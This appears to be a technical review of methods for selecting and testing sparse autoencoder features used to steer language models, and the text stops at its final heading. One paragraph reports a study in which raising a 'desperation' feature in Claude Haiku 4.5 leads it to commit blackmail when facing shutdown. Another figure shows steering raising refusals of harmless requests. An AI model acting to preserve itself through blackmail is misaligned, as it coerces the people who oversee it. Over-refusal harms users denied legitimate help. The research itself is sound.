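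LangFIR also uses its features to control which language a model translates into when the prompt doesn't name one. The score was the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. Over three models and twelve languages, LangFIR averaged 21.8. A vector made from differences in raw activations, which needs the same sentences in several languages, averaged 20.5. Naming the language in the prompt averaged 30.8. But on a second task, where the model read an English passage and answered questions about it in another language, prompting scored 10.8 and LangFIR 19.4.

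Without the random-token filter, the share of Llama's outputs in the right language fell by a factor of about 18. The amount of text mattered much less, since ten sentences worked about as well as a hundred.

### Comparing what the model does

Another approach is to keep the type of prompt fixed and compare what the model does with it. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, gave models passages that contradicted facts the models had memorised. Sometimes a model answered from the passage and sometimes from memory. Their method, SpARE, scores each feature by its mutual information with this behaviour:

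I(Z_j; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

Here Z_j is the feature's value, Y is the behaviour, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. The score is zero if the value and the behaviour are independent. It can detect any kind of dependence, including cases where intermediate values go with one behaviour and extreme values with the other. Because the score has no sign, SpARE uses the difference in means to decide which behaviour each selected feature goes with.

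To apply the formula to the example, we treat "task" and "control" as the two outcomes. If there are equal numbers of task and control texts and we record only whether a feature fires, A carries 0.004 bits, B 0.22 and C 0.62. A carries little information despite its large values because it fires in both kinds of text.

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, look for features that go with correct answers. They let the model answer a set of questions and calculate the correlation between each feature's value and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

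r_j = Cov(z_j, y) / √(Var(z_j) Var(y))

They measure z_j on the tokens that the model generates, not on those in the question, because the aim is to change the output. To steer, they add each selected feature's direction at every generated token, with a strength equal to that feature's average value on correct answers. One version uses a single feature, another uses the best feature from each layer, and a third uses only the best-per-layer features that help on validation questions.

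The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 2B, as percentages. The BBQ questions are about social groups and don't give enough information to answer, so a model should decline to guess. The HarmBench figure is the share of harmful requests that the model refused. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Method | MMLU | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2 | 59.5 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
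| CorrSteer, one feature | 53.0 | 62.4 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| CorrSteer, one per layer | 55.5 | 62.1 | 73.8 | 40.3 |
| CorrSteer, pruned | 54.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| SpARE, adapted | 55.0 | 64.8 | 65.4 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8 | – | – | 47.0 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that correlation selects better features than mutual information, but I don't think their table supports this. On MMLU, the two methods differ by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs, and on BBQ, SpARE beats the version with one feature per layer. The HarmBench gains are large, but they rest on 108 samples and vary a lot between runs. Every version lowers the score on GSM8K, and Cho and colleagues think this is because multi-step reasoning needs different steering at each step.

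Steering compares more favourably with fine-tuning on MMLU. Fine-tuning changed 2,724 answers, 41% of them for the worse. Steering with one feature per layer reached nearly the same accuracy but changed only 879 answers, 21% of them for the worse.

Much of the MMLU gain may have come from answering in the right format. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, but forcing the unsteered model to choose one of the letters A to D achieved more than three quarters of that gain, reaching 55.4%. Cho and colleagues tried to rule this explanation out by removing all features labeled as being about punctuation, code and other formatting, and the remaining features kept 89% of the average gain. But features labeled as being about medicine or mathematics could also make the model more likely to answer with a single letter, so this test doesn't rule out the format explanation.

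The other controls are weak too. Steering with random features gave 6.3% accuracy on MMLU, and selecting features after shuffling the correct and wrong labels gave 6.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these edits probably stopped the model from producing valid answers. The results show that poorly chosen features can do damage, but they are little evidence of why the chosen ones help.

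Some of the selected features also helped on other tasks. Those chosen on MMLU raised accuracy on the ambiguous BBQ questions to 64.0%, compared with 62.1% for features chosen on those questions. Cho and colleagues say that refusals of harmless requests stayed low with the refusal features, but in their own test of different strengths, the rate rose from 2.4% to 21.9% at the default setting.

### Gradients and learned masks

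All the scores above measure when a feature is active, and a feature can go along with a behaviour without causing it. One alternative is an output score, which measures how a feature changes the words a model predicts. Another is the gradient, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if the feature's value changed slightly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use

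A_j = average over prompts of |∂M/∂z_j|

where M is the model's score for the answer "True" minus its score for "False".

To estimate the effect of ablating a feature, we would multiply the gradient by the feature's value. If the gradient is 0.5 and the value is 2, ablating the feature should lower M by about 1. If the value is 0, ablating it has no effect, however large the gradient is. Tiwari and colleagues leave out this multiplication, so their score can rank a feature highly even if it rarely fires.

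They used the score to examine a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, in this case to predict whether a statement was true. They ranked the features of Gemma 2 9B twice, by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and by gradient. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Tiwari's team then told the model to answer deceptively and ablated different sets of features. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The random features are a weak comparison because the team matched them in number but not in how often they fire. Most features are off at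 any given token, so ablating random ones will usually change nothing.

A learned mask selects features jointly instead of scoring them one at a time. Each feature gets a weight m_j between 0 and 1, and training minimises

(error on the task when each z_j is multiplied by m_j) + λ Σ m_j

The second term pushes each feature's weight towards zero unless the feature is useful. *AutoNFS* (2025), a general method not designed for SAEs, passes the weights through a noisy S-shaped function to get a yes-or-no choice for each feature. The function becomes steeper during training, until nearly every weight is close to 0 or 1.

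Tiwari's team trained a mask to reproduce the probe's output from feature values. Ablating the mask's top 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features whose directions best matched the probe's. Accounting for how strongly features fire therefore made a big difference, even though the mask had never been trained on the model's own answers. If two features carry the same information, the penalty favours keeping only one, so the model may still use a feature that the mask leaves out.

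### Whether the top-ranked features are the best ones

Most of these methods rank the features and keep the top k, on the assumption that higher-scoring features are more useful. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested this assumption in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* with four selection rules: difference in means, SAIF, STA and SpARE. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B towards answering from a given passage, writing with positive sentiment and avoiding toxic language.

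As the number of features, k, rose from 100 to 1,500, success mostly increased quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues then built 32 sets of 100 features, each containing the top 50 and 50 random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. The top 100 were therefore not the best combination, though we would expect a few of the 32 sets to do better by luck.

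Their explanation is that an SAE often splits one concept among several similar features, some of which get low scores. Their method, neighbour-integrated selection, chooses some of the k features from the high-ranking "core" features and the rest from those features' nearest neighbours. The neighbours are the features among the top 2k with the most similar directions, and less similar neighbours contribute less to the steering vector. The table gives success rates in percent without and with this change.

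| Model and rule | Answering from the passage | Positive sentiment | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, means | 68.5 → 68.6 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 80.8 → 85.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAIF | 68.9 → 70.7 | 47.4 → 48.7 | 73.1 → 74.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, STA | 70.0 → 71.2 | 45.1 → 47.3 | 72.3 → 74.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, SpARE | 69.7 → 71.3 | 65.6 → 66.9 | 76.6 → 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, means | 58.5 → 59.7 | 46.9 → 47.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
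| Gemma 2 2B, SAIF | 58.9 → 59.5 | 47.6 → 48.4 | 72.9 → 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, STA | 58.9 → 60.0 | 50.0 → 50.5 | 73.7 → 74.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SpARE | 59.8 → 60.1 | 44.4 → 46.4 | 71.3 → 75.5 |

Every combination improved, but by only 1.4 points on average. On the newer and larger Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved, by at most 2.8 points. Liu and colleagues tuned the method's extra setting, the number of neighbours, for each task, and this tuning may account for part of these small gains.

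A separate test on toxicity gives better evidence that similarity matters. Core features plus their neighbours beat core features plus random ones by 2 to 6 points under all four rules. Simply selecting ten times as many features lowered success by 1 to 3 points.

No rule in the table is best for every task and model. For positive sentiment, before neighbours were added, SpARE had by far the highest success rate of the four rules on Llama and the lowest on Gemma. For answering from the passage, the rules' success rates were within two points of each other on each model.

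High success rates can also mislead. With larger values of k, selection by difference in means caused Llama to stop producing meaningful text, yet it scored extremely well on avoiding toxic language because the measure counts any non-toxic output as a success, including nonsense.

### What else a contrast picks up

Comparing two sets of texts finds features for everything that differs between them. Worked solutions to mathematics problems, used as task texts, differ from web pages, used as control texts, in vocabulary, layout and length as well as in mathematical content. Liu's team used difference in means to find features for toxicity, but only two of the top five had labels that obviously concerned offensive or angry language. The other three had labels about creativity, differing perspectives in relationships, and medical test results.

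Leaving out the control text makes this problem worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) keeps features that fire on at least 90% of a task's examples. In the worked example, this rule would select both A and C.

Ma and colleagues studied confounds in the search for "reasoning features". They used written-out reasoning about difficult mathematics problems and general questions as task text, and ordinary web text as the control. They cut all the text into 64-token pieces, so differences in length can't explain their results. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d and tested what made them activate.

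First, they inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases that activate a feature most. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, activated noticeably more after the insertion. If a feature represents reasoning, a stray "wait" or "therefore" shouldn't activate it much.

They then used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples to 248 features that had passed this test. For each feature, Gemini tried to write text that contained no reasoning but made the feature fire at more than half its maximum. It also paraphrased reasoning texts, keeping the logic intact, to try to push the feature below 5% of its maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

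Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that reasoning texts share one cue, such as a recurring word, which adds a component of size 1 to the activation. The rest of the reasoning also has size 1 in total, but it varies from text to text and is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 each. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5, the best sparse code shrinks every value by λ/2 = 0.25 and sets values smaller than that to zero. The cue is left with a value of 0.75, and almost everything else becomes zero, even if the dictionary contains all the right directions.

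Ma and colleagues used a strict test for genuine reasoning features. They tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by its strongest response, which raises the share counted as driven by words. The language model also had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Even good features, such as the one for Arabic script, have exceptions, so I would want to know how often features for simple concepts pass the same test before concluding much from the fact that none of the 248 features passed.

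The result is still strong evidence that a high contrast score doesn't justify calling a feature a reasoning feature. It doesn't show that SAEs fail to capture reasoning, because Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, and they note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

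## Features that detect a topic and features that produce it

A feature can fire reliably on a topic without making the model write about it. One example is the Gemma 2 2B feature that fires on months but makes the model write years. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that the encoder reads from the residual stream while the decoder direction writes to it, so what triggers a feature need not match what it adds. SAE training only requires the decoder direction to help rebuild the current activation. That activation holds both information about the current word and information the model uses to predict the next one, and a feature may carry either.

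### Turning a direction into a list of words

A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. A technique known as the logit lens applies the same step directly to a feature's direction:

ℓ(f) = W_Uᵀ LN(d_f)

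W_U is the unembedding matrix, and LN is the rescaling the model applies just before its last step. The tokens with the largest values in ℓ(f) are those the direction would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with the vectors (0, 1) for "hair", (1, 0) for "school" and (−1, 0) for "the". Without the rescaling, their dot products with d3 = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, so d3 promotes "hair" most and suppresses "the". In a real model, later layers also respond to the direction, so its actual effect can differ from these values.

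### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use the top 20 tokens on this list, L, to define two scores. For the input score, they collect 20 to 100 sentences on which a feature fires strongly and note the token in each where it fires most. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

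A high input score means that the feature fires on the same words that its direction promotes.

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's value by ten times the largest feature value on that prompt. They then find the token from L that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

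where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score, S_out, is P with the edit minus P without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the rank barely matters: even at rank 1,000, the factor in brackets is 0.996. In practice, the score is roughly how likely one word from the list becomes as the next token.

Two features in Gemma 2 show how different the scores can be. A feature in layer 8, whose list consists of forms of "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Raising it moderately had no relevant effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22, whose list consists of forms of "hair", has an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0, meaning that none of the tokens where it fired most strongly was on its list.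 Presumably it fires on words that often come before "hair". When it was raised, the model continued "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in every layer, or 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in between, both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both often promoted words that commonly follow the ones they fire on. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses", and a "long" feature made it write "term".

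The input score may work less well in other models. It compares the tokens a feature fires on with the tokens its direction promotes, and Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, while Llama 3.1 8B uses separate ones. When Liu and Deng compared Llama features' encoder weights with the vectors for reading tokens in, many early features matched a coherent group of words, but almost none did after the first third of the model. When they compared decoder directions with the vectors for predicting tokens, the share of matches rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Llama therefore also has detectors in early layers and producers in later ones, but the input score would probably miss many of the detectors.

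Arad's team tested whether the output score finds features that steer well by generating texts of up to 20 tokens from 50 openings and counting how many tokens came from the edited feature's list. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. A threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Removing the same number at random did not significantly improve the average.

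Some of this gain comes from the choice of layer, because features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 without any filtering. The test is also partly circular, since the output score and the success measure both depend on words from the same list. Filtering also raised scores on AxBench, a steering benchmark, and this result is more convincing because a language model rates the text.

### How far firing and effect diverge

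The two scores compare lists of words, so they cannot tell us how the topic a feature fires on relates to the one it promotes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had a language-model agent describe the two separately for 250 features in Gemma 2 2B. For 215 of them, both descriptions passed the team's tests. These features fell into three groups:

- In 29%, the two descriptions expressed the same concept. One feature fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
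- In 64%, the concepts were different but related. One feature fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai".
- In 7%, the evidence established no connection. One feature fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

For 71% of the features, what the feature fires on therefore differs from what it promotes, but some of these features could still steer a model towards the topic they fire on. For example, a feature in the middle group fires on legal citations and promotes "amended" and "statutes", which would still make a text sound more like legal writing. The tourism feature might suit someone who wants more writing about travel, but it would be a poor choice for getting advice on visas.

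A feature's effect can also change with the strength of the edit. Researchers usually check a label only by steering a single feature at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing the label across a "steering grid", which varies both the target of the edit (one feature, several features together or a random direction) and its strength.

In Qwen3 1.7B, the team tested a feature labeled as a disclaimer because it fired on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They asked the model about itself while adding different amounts of the feature's direction.

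| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Raising the feature reduced the number of disclaimers, which suggests that the label does not describe what the feature does. At a strength of +500, the model instead tended to write about being deep in contemplation. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so the model's output was already starting to degrade.

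A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting 200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. One would expect fewer disclaimers from the label, but not the change to "we".

This example is weaker evidence against the label than it seems, because subtracting a fixed amount can push a feature below zero, a range its label doesn't describe. The "we" voice may therefore be an effect of the opposite direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch. They attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down at the steering strengths that change its style, so we don't know how common such switches are.

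### Predicting which features will steer

Knowing in advance which of several similar features will change the output would save a lot of work. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) look at which later features each feature feeds into. They rank these connections by how strongly one feature's direction acts on the other and by how often the two are active together. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the model's MLPs compute, so the results may not carry over exactly to SAE features.

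The main example from Goel's team is a prompt asking for the colour of grass. Two features fire on "green" in this prompt, promote green-related words and have similar top examples. Suppressing the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The first connects to later features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green", while the second connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes. The team therefore asked for the hex value of green, and suppressing the second feature then changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

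A test of whether this generalises used ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top firing examples | 0.457 |
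| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing, and downstream connections helped modestly. But there were only ten groups, all made up of features that differed despite having similar descriptions, so the usual descriptions may do better on ordinary features.

Goel and colleagues also tried the method on features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, the model learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use for blackmail. It normally refuses to take part. Only one of the candidate features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Raising that feature made the model commit blackmail, and raising the others had no effect.

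The angles between feature directions also help predict how large a coefficient a feature needs. In the refusal experiments by Khan and colleagues, features with close neighbours mostly needed smaller coefficients. Given one easy-to-steer and one hard-to-steer feature chosen at random, the team's measures would rank the pair correctly 61% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and layer. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the closeness of a feature's neighbours predicted the required strength better (correlation of −0.44) than a trial run with a small coefficient did (−0.34).

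The relationship disappeared in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, and in Qwen3 8B, features with close neighbours were somewhat more likely not to reach the target at all. Khan's team had already removed features with little effect on the output. Their method therefore helps to choose a strength for a feature already known to affect the output, but it doesn't predict what the feature will make the model write.

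In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with clearer features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models. They measured interpretability by how well the features' descriptions predicted when the features fired. To measure steering, they had a language model rate whether the text included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

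The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and absent among the least sparse. A weak correlation makes sense because the interpretability measure depends only on when features fire.

Wang's team then selected features by how much raising them changes the model's confidence in its next token. They calculate

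C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

over the k most likely tokens, with and without the edit, and favour features with the largest change in either direction. The sign of the change is hard to interpret. If the two highest probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.9 and 0.05, the prediction gets sharper, but C₂ rises from 1.04 to 1.55, although Wang and colleagues treat a lower value as higher confidence. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change.

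On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.13 out of 2 without selection, 0.23 with the output score and 0.33 with Wang and colleagues' method. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but their average scores for the three models imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. Their method also tries several groups of features and keeps the one that steers best, which may explain part of its advantage. The output score is not a reliable filter everywhere. At a later layer of the same model, Liu and colleagues' figures imply that it did slightly worse than no filter, and the agent they built selected better features than either.

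Wang's team found almost no correlation (−0.07) between an SAE's interpretability and how much feature selection improved its steering. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. But they measured the percentage gain from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve, so the more interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection.

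### What the output score misses

Filtering by output score can discard useful features because the score measures only whether one of 20 fixed words becomes likely right after one neutral prompt. The hex-code feature would probably fail this test, since a colour code would be out of place after "In my experience,". The score could also miss a change such as the "we" voice, which affects the style of several sentences rather than one particular word.

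Some features may not promote a fixed list of words. A feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt should promote whichever word appears there. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* calls such features "pointer-like".

Other features mainly influence attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the others to determine which tokens to draw on. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to find features that should strongly affect this comparison in the next layer, and then ablated them. Ablating these features typically affected the targeted attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a matched feature for queries, and 9 to 37 times as much for keys. Their measure of this influence peaked in the middle layers, where Arad's team also found low input and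 output scores. A low output score there may therefore mean only that the feature works through other parts of the model.

Working through a mathematics problem probably depends on features that route and combine information, and these need not promote any particular word. Using the output score to find the features behind this task favours those that make the model mention mathematics over those that help it calculate.

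### Confirming a feature by intervention

We can use data on when features fire to pick candidates for a task, but we have to intervene on a feature to confirm that it affects the model's performance on that task. The intervention should match the planned use. A high output score shows that raising a feature adds certain words to the output. To find out whether the model relies on the feature, we have to ablate it and score the task again.

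In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on the shop sentences in which the model has to name the recipient. He found features that fire strongly when a particular name is the recipient. Ablating one lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7 logits on average, from a starting lead of 3.7, and had almost no effect on prompts about other recipients. The features therefore contribute to the answer, but the model can usually answer correctly without them. It still got 98% of the prompts right after he ablated 15 of them together.

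The most selective features did not have the largest effects when ablated. The feature for "Sid" fired 321 times as strongly when Sid was the recipient as when he was the giver, and ablating it lowered the lead by 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of only 19, but ablating it lowered the lead by 1.16. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56 across ten features. That is too few to establish a negative trend, but the result does not support choosing features by selectivity alone. The effects roughly halved when Munigety reworded the prompts, even though the features kept firing.

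In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that detect a single word, using several models. Ablation significantly lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. Ablations in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while those in late layers changed the output directly, so a detector can affect its word's logit even if it doesn't promote the word directly.

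Most of these effects were small. Ablating a feature for an ordinary noun changed the logit by more than 0.1 in 13% of cases, compared with 58% for numbers. The results also depended on the SAE. With Llama Scope features, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. So a feature that seems dispensable in one SAE may have a counterpart in another that the model depends on more.

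Ablation results also need a fairer comparison than the random features Tiwari's team used. Liu and Deng made one for features whose directions promote a coherent group of words. They matched each of these with a feature from the same layer that fired at the same token and had a direction of the same length, but did not promote such a group. Depending on the model and layer, ablating the coherent features changed the logit of their top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features.

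## What it can mean for a feature to be specific to one task

Ablation can show that a model uses a feature for a task, but that doesn't make the feature specific to the task, because the model might also use it for everything else. Researchers use the word "specific" for at least five properties.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Selective firing | The feature fires on the task and almost nowhere else | Measure what share of its firings in ordinary text come from the task |
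| Necessity | The model needs the feature for the task | Ablate the feature and score the task again |
| Sufficiency | Adding the feature is enough to bring the behaviour about | Raise the feature on prompts that don't normally produce the behaviour |
| Selective effect | Editing the feature spares other tasks | Make the edit and score other tasks |
| Consistent effect | Editing the feature does the same thing on every prompt | Repeat the edit on many prompts and compare the changes in the output |

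### How these properties come apart

We can infer little about a feature's effects from how selectively it fires. The feature that fires on months makes Gemma 2 2B write years, so it isn't sufficient for writing months. Munigety's highly selective feature for "Sid" had only a small effect when he ablated it.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, completely separated when features fire from what they do by shuffling the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature kept its detector but received another feature's direction. Scores on two standard tests of when features fire barely changed, while scores on the tests that edit features collapsed. In the first two tests, the score for classifying texts from a few features went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for predicting firing from descriptions stayed at 0.790.

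A component can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and MLPs that matter most for each of six tasks, including two-digit addition, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions. With one of their two methods, ablating a task's most important components usually hurt performance on that task far more than ablating random ones. But ablating the components found for a different task hurt performance about as much.

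A feature can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose ten features each add 1 to the score of the answer "France", and the model gives that answer whenever the total is above 5. Ablating any one feature leaves a total of 9, so the model still answers "France", and only ablating several of them together changes the answer. But on a prompt where all ten are off, raising one of them to 6 is enough to produce the answer. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about real SAEs, where steering a few features can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. Ablation removes the concept completely only if we have found all the features that represent it.

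Some tasks may not have a set of features that the model needs across prompts. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features. For indirect object identification, 256 features were among the most important on at least half of the prompts, yet ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own most important features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, because each prompt's own set contained more than 1,000 features.

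### Whether a feature does the same thing on every prompt

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests consistency by ablating one feature at a time on up to 64 prompts and recording how the logits change. One of its measures is the average similarity of these changes:

C = average of cos(Δ_i, Δ_k) over all pairs of different prompts i and k

Here Δ_i is the list of logit changes on prompt i. C is 1 if the ablation always pushes the logits in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated.

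The experiments used three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B and four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. In one task, the model has to copy the word that followed an earlier string of random words, and in another, apply a made-up rule such as "every storpist is a stopin". The selection rule picked 239 features, counting a feature once for each task and SAE in which it qualified. Only 3 of them pushed the logits in one steady direction, and 3 more had effects confined to a few directions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the other 159 fitted none of the patterns in the classification.

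Ablating the nine features from one SAE still lowered accuracy from 100% to 18% on a task in which the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words. A group of features can therefore be necessary for a task even if the individual features have no consistent effect on the logits.

Whether a feature's effect is consistent across prompts depends on whether we compare the logits or the task score. Suppose the model has to copy "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Ablating a copying feature might lower the logit for "apple" by 1 on the first prompt and the logit for "car" by 1 on the second. Written as changes to the two logits, these effects are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0. But the feature supported the right answer both times, so its effect on the task score was the same. Steering with a fixed direction requires similar logit changes across prompts, while disabling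 the model's ability to copy only requires that the right answer lose support on every prompt.

Features for stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had structured effects more often, but these effects usually spanned several directions. Of about 10,600 features that were selected for carrying a city's country and fired on enough prompts to test, only 25 had an effect with one steady direction.

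### When the task is rare

Even selective firing is easy to overestimate, because most tests contain a far higher proportion of task text than a model would normally process. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of task texts and 1% of other texts. If a test has equal numbers of both, about 99% of the texts it fires on will be task texts, and the feature will look almost perfectly selective.

Now suppose that only 1 text in 1,000 belongs to the task. Among 100,000 texts, 100 belong to the task, and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 texts. Only 90 of its 1,089 firings, or about 8%, are on the task.

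As a formula, with b for the share of all texts that belong to the task:

share of firings on the task = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.01(1 − b))

To raise this share to one half at the same b, the feature could fire on only 0.09% of other texts. A control set of 1,000 texts would then contain about one firing, which is too few to measure the rate well. A filter that keeps features firing on at most 1% of control text, like the one Farrell and colleagues used, would keep the feature in the example.

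Some features are much more specific. The figures for the Arabic-script feature in Bricken and colleagues' model imply that it fired about 3,300 times as often on an Arabic token as on a non-Arabic one, compared with a ratio of 90 in the worked example.

The right value of b depends on how the edited model will be used. If it only answers arithmetic questions, the feature firing on 1% of poems would hardly matter. In a general assistant, ablating the feature would affect eleven unrelated texts for every task text, though many of these effects might be too small to notice.

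### Reading a table of ablation results

We measure selective effect by ablating the features and scoring the model on several tasks. Suppose we are looking for arithmetic features and have two candidate sets, P and Q. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when we ablate each set.

| Set | Arithmetic | Code | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 35 | 2 |
| Q | 20 | 1 | 1 |

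A common measure of specificity is the drop on the target task minus the average drop on the others. This gives 40 − 18.5 = 21.5 for P and 20 − 1 = 19 for Q. P scores higher, even though ablating it hurts code nearly as much as arithmetic, while ablating Q affects almost nothing except arithmetic.

The summary rewards a large drop on the target task, and the average hides the damage to code behind the small loss in translation. Other summaries give a different answer:

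| Summary | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Target drop minus average other drop | 21.5 | 19 |
| Target drop minus largest other drop | 5 | 19 |
| Target drop divided by average other drop | 2.2 | 20 |

The result depends on which tasks we include. If we added seven tasks that neither set affects, such as naming capital cities, the average other drop for P would fall to 4.1 and its score would rise to 35.9, while Q's score would rise only to 19.8.

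Ratios, however, become unstable when the drops on the other tasks are small. With 200 test prompts per task, a drop of 1 point means two more wrong answers, and another two on each of the other tasks would halve Q's ratio. I would report the whole table and use a summary only for quick comparisons.

Li and Subramani use a similar summary, which they call the specificity gap, but they keep the task fixed and change the features. For arithmetic, the gap would be the drop caused by ablating arithmetic's own features minus the average drop caused by ablating other tasks' features. This avoids mistaking a fragile task, which any edit would damage, for one that depends on particular features. But it doesn't show what ablating the arithmetic features does to code.

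The average gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, 29.7% for individual MLP neurons, and about zero for whole heads and MLPs. Despite the large gap for SAE features, four of the six tasks lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy, on average, when Li and Subramani ablated features found for other tasks.

### What a fair test needs

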